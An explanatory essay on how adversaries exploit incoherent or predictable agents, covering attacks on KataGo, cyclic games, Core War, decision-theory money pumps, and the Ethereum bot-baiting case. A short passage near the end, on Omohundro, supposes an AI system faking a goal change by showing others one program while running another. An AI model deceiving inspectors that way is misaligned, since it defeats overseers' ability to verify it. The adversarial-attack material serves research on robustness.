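From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started a small share of its self-play games (at first 0.08 percent) from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo had won all 50 of its games against the original adversary with just 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

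Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed up by testing later versions of this defense and two of their own. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a way to win and KataGo then trained against it. In the other, they built a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the flaw came from the design of KataGo's network. These are the results of attackers that trained against each defense, including one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research nonprofit FAR.AI:

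| Defense | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
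| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back.

The defenses helped somewhat. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, and the new attacker won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97 percent for the original attack on undefended KataGo. But an attacker needs to find only one attack that the defender can't handle, and the new attacker used less than 5 percent as much computing power as the program it was attacking.

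In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a program might become fully robust if researchers could find a large variety of attacks with less computing power. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a faster way to search for weak spots that doesn't require training an adversary. Tseng and colleagues also suggest trying methods such as policy-space response oracles, or letting the defender keep learning during attacks.

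### Why did self-play miss it?

In theory, idealized forms of self-play lead to an equilibrium, and nobody can exploit an equilibrium strategy. Self-play also gives a program an opponent that is equally trained to win, so one might expect the training to expose the program's mistakes.

But a program's copy has the same blind spots. If KataGo fails to detect that its ring of stones can be captured, so does its copy, which then doesn't attempt the capture. The mistake doesn't lose games in training, so training doesn't correct it. Tseng and colleagues suggest something similar, that an opponent with the same strength and reasoning discourages exploration. They can't be sure of this explanation, but their vision transformer is vulnerable too, so the problem isn't limited to KataGo's type of network.

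Forgetting may also play a part. Timbers and colleagues guess that their Go program had encountered positions like those in its defeats only at the very start of training, and had since forgotten that they led to a loss.

### Did the flaw go away or move?

A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* compared this kind of training to squeezing a balloon, which only moves the bulge somewhere else. This fits the cyclic attacks fairly well. The new attacks vary the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it, but they all capture a ring. KataGo's developer made the same point in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, referring to the new attacker from the nine-round experiment and the one that beat the vision transformer.

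Humans find all these versions about equally easy to handle, and a player can explain the defense to a beginner. The programs seem to have learned to recognize the particular rings they had lost to, without learning the general rule that an opponent can capture a ring. Training made the flaw smaller and harder to find but didn't remove it.

The gift attack is harder to interpret. The training may have introduced the flaw it exploits, or the flaw may have been there from the beginning and gone unnoticed because the cyclic attack was easier.

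### The goal stayed the same

In both StarCraft and Go, exploiters improved the programs they trained against and found weaknesses that ordinary opponents had missed. This supports the view that flaws can survive for a long time unless someone is looking for them. The training also moved play toward equilibrium, since a program with fewer weaknesses loses less to the strategy that best counters it.

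These results are much weaker evidence that exploiters make an agent's preferences coherent. The rules of the game defined winning, and winning was the programs' goal throughout. KataGo lost its ring of stones because it wrongly believed the ring was safe, not because it had circular preferences about the results of its games. Better training corrected some of its beliefs and changed its strategy, but its goal stayed the same.

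A closer test would train an exploiter to make offers to a trading agent, and then train the agent on its losses. If the results resembled those in Go, the agent would soon refuse the cycles that had cost it money, but a new exploiter would find others. The agent might also learn to turn down suspicious offers while keeping its circular preferences. KataGo didn't have that option, because a Go player can't refuse to play.

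## Why may constant competition produce cycles and not improvement?

The Go programs and their attackers kept adapting to each other, and the programs got somewhat harder to beat. But in some games, players who keep adapting to each other cycle through the same strategies without getting better.

The fruit trader's customer has intransitive preferences, but a cycle can also arise between players whose preferences are consistent. Rock-paper-scissors is a nontransitive game, meaning that its rules let strategies beat one another in a circle, whoever is playing. Suppose both players prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing. One expects rock and plays paper. The other comes to expect paper and switches to scissors, so the first switches to rock. Both are coherent and choose the best move given what they expect.

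*Intransitively winning chess players' positions* (Poddiakov, 2022) discusses dice with the same property. For example, suppose die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. The higher roll wins. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each five times out of nine.

Someone who picks die A over B, B over C and C over A looks like the fruit trader's customer, but she wants to beat her opponent's die. If her opponent has A, she will pay a cent to swap B for C and then stop, because C is the best die against A.

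Suppose her opponent can also swap dice for a cent, and they bet a dollar on each roll. Changing from the worse die to the better one is worth about 22 cents a roll, so whoever has the worse die will swap. If she starts with C and he starts with A, he changes to B, she to A, he to C, she to B, he to A, and she to C. They now have the dice they started with, and each has paid three cents. The fruit trader's customer lost the same amount, but here both players have consistent preferences and the dice seller didn't need to exploit anyone.

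### Skill and circles

Most games reward skill but also contain some cycles, in which strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any two-player zero-sum game in which both sides have the same options is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. They write φ(v, w) for how well strategy *v* does against strategy *w*, so that φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

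In a purely transitive game, each strategy has a skill rating *f*, and the result is the difference between the two ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Take an invented war game with three strategies: attack early, build up the economy, or defend. If their ratings are 1, 0 and −1, the row player's results are:

| | Against attack | Against build | Against defend | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
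| Build | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defend | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In a purely cyclic game, each strategy averages zero against the whole population, so its wins against some opponents cancel its losses to others:

| | Against attack | Against build | Against defend | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Build | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defend | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two tables gives a game with both parts:

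| | Against attack | Against build | Against defend | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Build | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defend | 1 | −4 | 0 | −1 |

Defending has the lowest rating but still beats attacking, which has the highest. If the 3s in the cyclic table were 1s, attacking would beat both of the others and there would be no cycle. For a cycle to exist, the cyclic part must outweigh the difference in skill.

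To separate the parts again, one can follow the recipe in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the split to training language models. A strategy's rating is its average result against the population, and whatever the ratings don't explain is the cyclic part. (*Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) starts from the same split.)

The ratings therefore depend on how common each strategy is in the population. The averages above count each strategy equally. If half the players defended, a quarter attacked and a quarter built, attacking would average 0.5, building 1 and defending −0.75. Building would then look like the most skillful strategy, although the result between any two strategies would be the same as before.

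In a transitive game, a player who learns to do better against one opponent does better against all of them, so training against the latest rival is enough to improve overall. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this fails when a game has a large cyclic part, because a player can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another. It can also be hard to tell which kind of game one is playing. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper, and never scissors, would conclude that paper was better.

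### Most of the circles are in the middle

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much the strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The middle is wide because middling players have many styles of play, each of which beats some of the others. The top is narrow because the best players have fewer weaknesses for a particular style to target, and the bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everybody.

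The researchers tested this on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Go on tiny boards and StarCraft II. For every game except StarCraft II, they made about 1,000 players from standard search programs. They varied how far ahead the programs searched, added random variation, and included some programs that tried to lose. Every player then played every other player.

To measure the circles, they calculated an equilibrium mixture from all the strategies and put the strategies it included into a first cluster. They then removed those strategies and repeated the process with the rest, forming a new cluster each time, until none remained. Strategies in earlier clusters are more skillful, and larger clusters contain more circularity. In a purely transitive game without ties, every cluster contains one strategy. In the invented war game, attack, build and defend would together form the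 first cluster, and a player who lost to all three would be in the next. In the real games, the largest clusters contained strategies of middling skill.

A thousand players is a tiny sample, since even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies. The StarCraft result is also harder to interpret because its players came from AlphaStar's league, where agents trained to beat earlier agents. Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the shape may reflect this training more than the game.

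In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) object that computer-made strategies may not resemble human ones. They used records of over a billion human games from two chess websites and found the same shape. Cycles were most common at ratings between 1300 and 1700, which is about where most players are. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles keep people from improving, but this is weak evidence because most players would have middling ratings anyway. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape for xiangqi (Chinese chess), also using human players' ratings.

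Some games, such as Colonel Blotto, have a different shape. Players divide coins among several areas. Whoever puts more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. With ten coins and three areas, a division of 0, 6 and 4 beats 6, 4 and 0, which beats 4, 0 and 6, which beats 0, 6 and 4. In the version that Czarnecki and colleagues tested, the clusters kept growing as play got stronger. A skilled player has to mix many divisions because each one loses to another.

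### How many opponents are enough?

The spinning top suggests how varied an agent's opponents must be for training to improve it. Czarnecki and colleagues consider a simplified game with layers of strategies. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a fixed number of past strategies and repeatedly replaces one with a new strategy that beats them all.

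Suppose rock, paper and scissors make up one layer. Training that keeps only one of them at a time can cycle forever without leaving the layer. If it keeps all three, any strategy that beats them all must come from a higher layer, because nothing in this one does. Progress is guaranteed once training keeps at least as many strategies as there are in the largest layer it has to get through.

The researchers found this pattern when they simulated training with the players they had collected. Training cycled when the collection was small, but above a certain size, which differed between games, it almost always reached the strongest strategy. One past strategy was enough in a purely transitive game, but no number was enough in a purely cyclic one.

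In practice, nobody can know how wide the layers of a large game are without examining all of it. But an agent that starts out strong needs fewer kinds of opponent, because it begins above the widest part of the spinning top. This may help explain why AlphaStar benefited from first imitating human players.

### The Red Queen

Biologists have a name for constant adaptation that leaves rivals no further ahead of one another. Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973 to explain why groups of species seemed as likely to go extinct after a long history as after a short one. If a species' rivals are always evolving, it must keep evolving just to survive. The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. (Other biologists think changes in the physical environment, such as the climate,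 matter more than competition.)

A rock-paper-scissors population shows how this can happen. Suppose each player always makes the same move, and a move's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average winnings. The population starts with the mixture from the previous section, half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors:

| Stage | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Growing fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
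| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | Paper |
| 2 | 40.5% | 40.5% | 19% | Paper |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 25% | Scissors |
| 4 | 19% | 40.5% | 40.5% | Scissors |
| 5 | 25% | 25% | 50% | Rock |
| 6 | 40.5% | 19% | 40.5% | Rock |
| 7 | 50% | 25% | 25% | Paper |

Paper does well at first because rock is common. As paper spreads, scissors does better, and as scissors spreads, rock comes back. At each stage, selection favors the move that does best against the current population. Yet the population's average winnings are always zero, and it ends up with exactly the mix of moves it started with. Someone who watched only the first three stages might think that paper was winning permanently.

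Rivals can also stay level while both improve. If two chess players each gain 100 rating points, their chances against each other stay the same, but both now beat opponents they used to lose to. Results between current rivals therefore can't show whether they are improving or going in circles. Testing them against opponents who haven't been adapting to them can.

### Programs that crash one another

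Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, ran such a test with Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory. Each warrior tries to crash the others and be the last one running, for example by writing an instruction into memory that stops any process that runs it.

A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and revised old ones. In each round, the system tried many revisions and kept the one that did best against previous winners. The researchers then tested the winners against warriors written by humans.

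The first experiment was a single round of training against each of 294 human warriors. For 96.3 percent of these, at least one of the resulting programs could win or draw. But the average program could beat or draw with only 27.9 percent of them, so the training had mostly produced programs suited to particular opponents.

In 96 separate contests run over many rounds, the winners of later rounds generally did better against 317 human warriors, even though they were training against one another's predecessors, so the adaptation was not just cyclical. One of the better programs beat or drew with about 85 percent of the human warriors.

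Some warriors did form cycles, in which one beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. There were 77 percent fewer cycles when each new warrior trained against up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest. This fits the theory that varied opponents help training escape a cycle.

More surprisingly, programs also became more general when they trained only against the latest winner, possibly because the system always started its search from all the previous winners' code. It could therefore still draw on old solutions when programs no longer faced old opponents.

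Across the 96 contests, the winners also became slightly more alike in how they performed against the human warriors, although their code didn't become more alike. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The effect was visible only when they combined many contests, and their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

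Commenting on the experiment, the newsletter Import AI (2026) predicts that this kind of competition will lead to sustained, broad improvement in AI systems. The experiment supports this prediction when past opponents or their solutions remain available. It gives less reason to expect such improvement from an agent that adapts to one opponent at a time and keeps nothing from earlier contests.

### General soundness or the latest answer?

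Adaptive exploiters could keep agents switching back and forth between ways of reasoning without ever making the agents' preferences coherent. Suppose many agents have the same circular preferences as the fruit trader's customer. Short-sighted agents lose to the original three swaps, and agents that reason backward lose to a trader who announces his offers.

If most agents are short-sighted, exploiters will use the three swaps. Developers might respond by making agents reason backward. Exploiters would then switch to announcing their offers, and developers would find that short-sighted agents were now doing better. Each change would be a sensible response to recent losses, but the agents' preferences would remain just as circular.

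A coherent agent, like a strategy from a higher layer, would lose to neither scheme. But as long as exploiters use only one scheme at a time, an agent with a countermeasure to that scheme does just as well, and adding the countermeasure may be much easier than removing every inconsistency. Coherence has an advantage only if an agent is likely to face both schemes before its developers can adjust it.

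Even then, selection would favor any defense that worked against both, such as refusing every unsolicited offer. In Core War, the most successful warriors tended to run many copies of their process at once, so that an opponent had to stop all of them. This made them hard to beat in general, but it didn't require them to have consistent preferences.

Exploits of inconsistency may also be too specific to put general pressure on agents. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their own training method: it can produce many specialists if every agent has a weakness that no other agent shares. Circular preferences could easily be weaknesses of this kind. A trader who has learned to exploit one agent's circular preferences about fruit has not learned how to exploit another agent's circular preferences about minerals.

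Developers can counteract this by keeping old exploiters and testing each new agent against all of them. Open competition includes no such tests. Exploiters will abandon a scheme once it stops making money, and agents that no longer encounter it lose nothing by dropping their defenses. The scheme can then become profitable again, just as rock does when scissors have driven out most of the paper.

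## Do adversaries punish incoherence or predictability?

To exploit an agent, a counterparty usually has to predict what it will do. But an incoherent agent can be harder to predict than a coherent one. In the table below, an agent is transparent if others can observe or infer its preferences, rules or next move, and opaque otherwise.

| | Transparent | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Can lose to anyone who profits from predicting it, but can also earn trust | Is hard to exploit, but also hard to trust |
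| Incoherent | Can lose to predictors and to money pumps | Loses mainly by chance, until someone works out its preferences |

The fruit trader's customer is both incoherent and transparent, so its losses don't show which weakness causes them. Cases where an agent has only one of them are more informative.

### Coherent and easy to predict

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The first player wins $1 from the second if the coins match, and loses $1 to the second if they don't. Suppose the second player chooses heads 60 percent of the time and the first player knows it. The first player then chooses heads every time, wins 60 percent of the rounds, and gains an average of $0.60 − $0.40 = $0.20 a round.

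The second player may be coherent. If he believes that his opponent is equally likely to choose heads or tails, every way of playing has an expected value of zero, so choosing heads 60 percent of the time is as good as anything else. Choosing each side half the time isn't enough to protect him, because if he alternates, an opponent who notices will win every round.

The losing player in matching pennies has a false belief about his opponent and can't quit the game. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a buyer who fully understands his situation and could refuse to buy, but still hands over his money. They are arguing against causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it would cause. They consider it probably the most popular version of expected utility theory.

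A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and both know this.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's degrees of belief that she predicted he would buy the first box or the second, and let p₀ be his degree of belief that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so the chance of this is p₀ + p₂. For the second box, the chance is p₀ + p₁. Together these come to

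(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

which is at least 1, so at least one of the boxes has a chance of ½ or more. That box is worth at least ½ × $3 = $1.50 to him on average, and it costs $1. Since nothing he does now can change what is in the boxes, causal decision theory tells him to buy.

But whichever box he buys, there is a 75 percent chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, so the seller gains 25 cents.

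Under evidential decision theory, the main rival theory, he judges each act by how he would expect things to turn out if he learned he had chosen it. If he learned he had bought a particular box, he would expect it to contain 75 cents, so he keeps his dollar. Followers of both theories maximize expected utility, but they calculate it with different probabilities.

The buyer makes one choice from one consistent set of beliefs, so his mistake, if he makes one, isn't the kind of incoherence that money pumps exploit. The seller doesn't deceive him, and she doesn't need to know more than he does. She only needs a buyer whose choice someone can predict, and Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the predictor could be a third party who fills the boxes and hands them to her without letting her look inside.

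She can also turn his average loss into a certain one. Suppose she makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects to lose 25 cents on it. He therefore pays to cancel, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. This version does involve an inconsistency, because he judges the purchase differently on Monday than he will on Tuesday.

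### Replies on behalf of the buyer

The seller could still profit even if real followers of causal decision theory were hard to predict, because she doesn't need to be right 75 percent of the time. She would be right half the time by guessing which of the two boxes the buyer will take, and any improvement on that is enough. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. At least one box still looks worth $1.05 or more to the buyer, but the one he takes is worth 0.45 × $2.10 = 94.5 cents on average.

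People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in its opponents' moves. By October 2020, it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost. A computer program that always does the same thing in the same situation is even easier to predict, since anyone with a copy can run it to find out what it will do.

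The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict the coin, he has an even chance of getting $3 for his dollar and gains 50 cents on average. But causal decision theory never favors tossing the coin over choosing a box himself. At most it allows the toss when the boxes look equally good, and the seller can prevent this by always adding a cent to one of them. If she can see him toss the coin, she can also empty both boxes when he does. Tossing it would then lose him his dollar, so he goes back to choosing a box himself.

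Another defense is to accept the loss but deny that it counts against the theory. Schwarz does this for Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000. A second contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Schwarz holds that taking both is rational because it gets you $1,000 more than taking only the second, whatever the second contains. He accepts that people who reason this way usually leave with $1,000, while those who take only the second box usually leave with $1 million.

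A defender could likewise claim that the buyer made the best of the boxes as they stood, but this is less convincing here because the buyer could have kept his dollar, whereas someone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes never pays to be worse off. A person might also reasonably ignore Newcomb's problem because nobody is going to give away $1 million to test a prediction. But Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an agent who volunteers to lose money gives others a reason to put it in that position.

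Other defenders might try to repair the theory by allowing only acts that would still look best once you knew you were going to choose them. None of the buyer's three options passes this test. If he knew he would buy one box, he would rather have the other. If he knew he would buy neither, he would expect both to be full and would want to buy one. Another possible repair is to stick to whatever plan would have looked best at the start. That would stop him from paying 20 cents on Monday, but it doesn't help when there is only one decision to make.

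A third repair does work. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. One set has the first box probably empty and another has the second probably empty, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He no longer has a definite degree of belief about each box, and in general his choices won't fit any expected utility calculation. This makes him less coherent by the definition used since the first section, but he stops losing money.

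Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the example is "devastating" for causal decision theory in its usual form. The example shows that coherence doesn't guarantee protection from predictors. But it gives no reason to think that coherent agents in general lose to them, because evidential decision theory also avoids the loss.

### Incoherent and hard to read

Bales argued that others would probably have to know a system's preferences for exploitation to become likely. An agent that hides its preferences can therefore be safer than they suggest. A bookmaker who knows that an agent believes a claim and its denial to degree 0.6 each can make 20 cents by selling it a $1 bet on each at 60 cents apiece. A bookmaker who knows only that the two degrees of belief add up to slightly more than 1 might charge 51 cents per bet and make two cents.

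He can do better next time by starting with a high price and lowering it until the agent accepts, because every offer the agent accepts or refuses reveals something about what it wants. If the fruit trader knew that his customer's preferences ran in a circle but not in which direction, he could find out with a single offer. The customer would either swap its apple for a quince and a cent or refuse, and if it refused, he would know to offer a pear instead.

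An agent could limit its losses by never dealing with the same trader twice. Suppose 300 strangers, who don't share what they learn, each offer the customer one of the two fruits it doesn't have, chosen at random, for a cent. It accepts about half of the offers and pays about $1.50, compared with $3 to a single trader who knew its preferences. The strangers' ignorance only halves the loss because they can so easily exploit this inconsistency by accident. If the circle were in the middle of a ranking of 100 goods, their ignorance would reduce the loss by much more, as an earlier example showed.

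Hiding is especially difficult for software. An exploiter who can buy access to an AI agent can test it in private as often as he likes, and what he learns may work on every other copy. KataGo's attackers found its weaknesses this way.

### Unpredictable on purpose

When an adversary profits from guessing an agent's next move, acting at random can be a better defense than secrecy, because it still works after the adversary has learned everything about the agent. In matching pennies, a player who chooses by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average, even if the opponent knows about the coin.

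Evolution seems to have produced something similar. The biologists P. M. Driver and D. A. Humphries used the term "protean behavior" for erratic movements that make an animal hard to catch, after Proteus, the Greek sea god who escaped capture by changing shape. Some moths, for example, loop and dive when they hear a bat close by. If a moth always turned left, bats could learn to aim left. A moth that sometimes turns left and sometimes right in the same circumstances might seem to have inconsistent preferences, but the variation may keep it alive.

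Professional athletes also mix their choices, though they still leave some pattern to exploit. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) found that tennis players won about equally often when serving to either side of the receiver, as theory predicts for players who mix well. But the players switched sides too often for their serves to be random.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the program running it usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities, but the model's choices won't necessarily be evenly spread. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *How Random Is Random?*, asked models to produce sequences of coin flips and found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 had nearly all the human biases they tested for, often in a stronger form. The older GPT-3.5 behaved more randomly. These models are all old now, and newer ones may do better.

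A player can lose as much from a bias in the order of its choices as from a preference for heads. If a model chooses heads exactly half the time but switches sides in 60 percent of rounds, an opponent who always bets on a switch gains 20 cents a round on average, the same as against the player who favored heads. An agent with a random number generator can avoid this if it recognizes that it needs to be unpredictable and follows the generator's output.

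Making a model more consistent can make it easier to exploit for an opponent who predicts its choices. Claude Opus 5 chose the same coffee 48 times out of 50, which would protect it from a trader who profits when it changes its mind. But if it were as predictable in matching pennies, played for a dollar a round, an opponent who guessed right 96 percent of the time would gain 92 cents a round on average.

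Randomness helps protect an agent when an adversary has to guess its choices correctly, but a money pump doesn't require correct guesses. As an earlier example showed, a trader can profit from an agent's random variation in choices even if the trader can't predict any of them.

### Bait for trading bots

In April 2023, two brothers made about $25 million in 12 seconds by predicting what other people's trading programs would do. The programs traded on Ethereum, a public record of cryptocurrency transactions that no central authority runs. Transactions wait in a public queue until a participant called a validator adds a batch of them, known as a block, to the record.

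Since anyone can watch the queue of pending trades, bots look for ones that are about to move a price. Suppose someone is about to buy a large amount of a token that costs $1. A bot buys first, which pushes the price up to $1.02. The buyer then pays more than she expected and pushes the price up further, and the bot sells at $1.03. Traders call this a sandwich. Even if her preferences are coherent, the buyer loses because the bot can see her trade before it goes through.

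The bots themselves were also predictable. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno planned for months and learned how their victims traded. CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024) reports that they set up 16 validators and targeted three bots that lacked certain checks. As prosecutors described it, the scheme then worked as follows:

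1. The brothers placed eight trades in the queue as bait.
2. The bots followed their rule and built sandwiches around these trades. They spent about $25 million on thinly traded tokens, which they planned to sell moments later.
3. Software called MEV-Boost, which most validators used, was supposed to hide a block's contents until the validator had committed to it with a digital signature. One of the brothers' validators sent a false signature, and a flaw in the software caused it to reveal the block anyway.
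4. The brothers kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of their own tokens, which took the money that the bots had just put in. The bots were left with tokens that prosecutors called effectively worthless.

The validator paid a penalty of one ether, worth about $1,800 at the time, according to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*.

The brothers' lawyers disputed parts of this account in *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), including the claim that the tokens were hard to trade. They also argued that the brothers had made no false statements and that the bots lost money on their own pre-programmed trades.

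Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and related offenses. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial after a three-week trial because the jury could not agree in three days of deliberation. On November 16, 2026, she acquitted both brothers. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that she found no material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. The bait contained no promise to the bots, and the brothers' trades did go through less than a minute later. The government also had not shown that a validator's signature was a promise to publish a valid block. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes the judge as leaving open whether the brothers' conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes."

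Nothing in these accounts suggests that the bots had inconsistent preferences. They wanted to buy low and sell high, and their rule could make money as long as the middle trade of the sandwich went through. They lost because someone knew the rule and could change that trade, so making their preferences more coherent wouldn't have helped. A bot that skipped half of its opportunities at random would have taken about four of the eight baits, but also given up half of its ordinary profits. Better checks on whether the middle trade was still there would have cost much less.

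Predictability alone didn't produce the $25 million, which also required a software flaw. But baiting such bots wasn't new. The defense brief cites a 2021 CoinDesk report about a trader who made $250,000 by "poisoning" them.

### When it pays to be predictable

Newcomb's problem rewards a predictable agent. If the predictor can tell that you will take only one box, you get $1 million. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that even causal decision theory recommends committing to one box before the predictor makes her prediction, and paying to do so if necessary.

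The economist Thomas Schelling made commitments of this kind famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a negotiator can gain power by visibly giving up the freedom to back down. In the earlier example, the seller would accept $60 and the buyer would pay up to $100. If the seller learns the buyer's limit, she can hold out for $99. But if she knows he has bound himself never to pay more than $65, the best she can do is take $65. She can predict the buyer's behavior in both cases, but in the second he is following a rule that favors him.

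This works only if the commitment is believable and comes first. If the seller has meanwhile bound herself to accept no less than $95, she and the buyer make no deal and lose the $40 they could have shared.

Commitments can also help the other side. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would promise not to, but has no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggests that the victim could make his promise believable by confessing to something damaging that the kidnapper could reveal if he broke it.

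Computer programs may be able to do this more directly, by letting others inspect their code. Suppose each of two programs can pay $1 to give the other $3. Each does better by keeping its dollar, whatever the other does, so two programs that can't read each other's code may both pay nothing. If they can read each other's code, each could follow the rule "pay if the other program is identical to me". Two copies would both pay, and each would gain $2. A program that changed its rule to keep its dollar would no longer be identical, so it would receive nothing.

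Omohundro suggested in 2008 that an AI system might even change its own goals for such reasons. For instance, a system that visibly came to value revenge could deter attackers who would otherwise expect it not to retaliate. The opponent would have to believe that the change was real, and a system has an obvious motive to fake it. It might show others one program and run another, or arrange to restore its old goals later. But where honest systems can prove what they will do, a system that refuses inspection may look as if it is hiding something.

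### What would competition select for?

Whether an agent benefits from transparency depends on what share of its counterparties are adversaries. Suppose an agent that others can read gains an extra $1 from each partner who trusts it and loses $2 to each adversary who predicts it. It makes a net gain as long as fewer than a third of its counterparties are adversaries. With 10 adversaries among 100 counterparties, it gains $90 and loses $20, but with 50 it gains $50 and loses $100.

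The agent could do better still by being open about only some things. A company can publish its refund policy and keep its highest bid secret. An AI agent could likewise prove that it will honor any deal it signs, without revealing the most it would pay. If this is feasible, competition may favor agents that disclose selectively over those that reveal everything or nothing.

Coherence can protect an agent even when everyone knows its preferences. A coherent agent with foresight won't pay for something it could have kept for free, at least when nobody has based the offers on a prediction of its choices. Hiding a circular preference protects an agent only until someone finds it, and choosing at random doesn't stop a money pump at all. Coherence should therefore matter more as agents become more transparent, whether because partners demand transparency or because exploiters can study copies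 of the agents.

But a commitment can provide much of the same protection. If the fruit trader's customer commits never to pay for a swap, and the trader can see this, the trader has no reason to approach it, even though its preferences are still circular. The customer would miss some good deals, as it would by refusing all unsolicited offers, but developers may still choose this rule as the easier fix. The rule would also make the customer more predictable, but not in a way that helps the trader.

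## Which market rules and safeguards protect naive agents?

The fruit trader's customer could protect itself by committing never to pay for a swap. A market can also protect agents that take no precautions, by preventing their losses, reversing them afterward or making someone else pay for them.

### Rules that make honesty safe

The second-price auction is the best-known rule of this kind. A bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to her, because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. Economists call a rule strategy-proof when telling the truth is the best strategy whatever others do.

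The second-price rule also makes spying useless to her rivals. In the earlier example, the item was worth $30 to A and $24 to B. If B learned that A was going to bid $20 in a first-price auction, he could bid $20.01 and gain $3.99. In a second-price auction, A bids $30, and B could beat her only by paying $30 and losing $6.

A dishonest seller can still profit. If he sees A's bid and adds a fake one of $29.99, she pays that instead of the $24 she should have paid. The rule protects naive bidders only if someone prevents such bids.

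It also assumes that bidders know what things are worth to them. Suppose an agent values a lamp at $30 when the listing calls it vintage and at $20 when the listing calls it used. If the highest other bid is $25, the agent will buy the lamp only if it is listed as vintage. The fruit trader could even run his money pump through second-price auctions, by selling each swap at a minimum price of one cent. His customer would win all three and end up with its original apple after paying three cents.

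### School places in Boston

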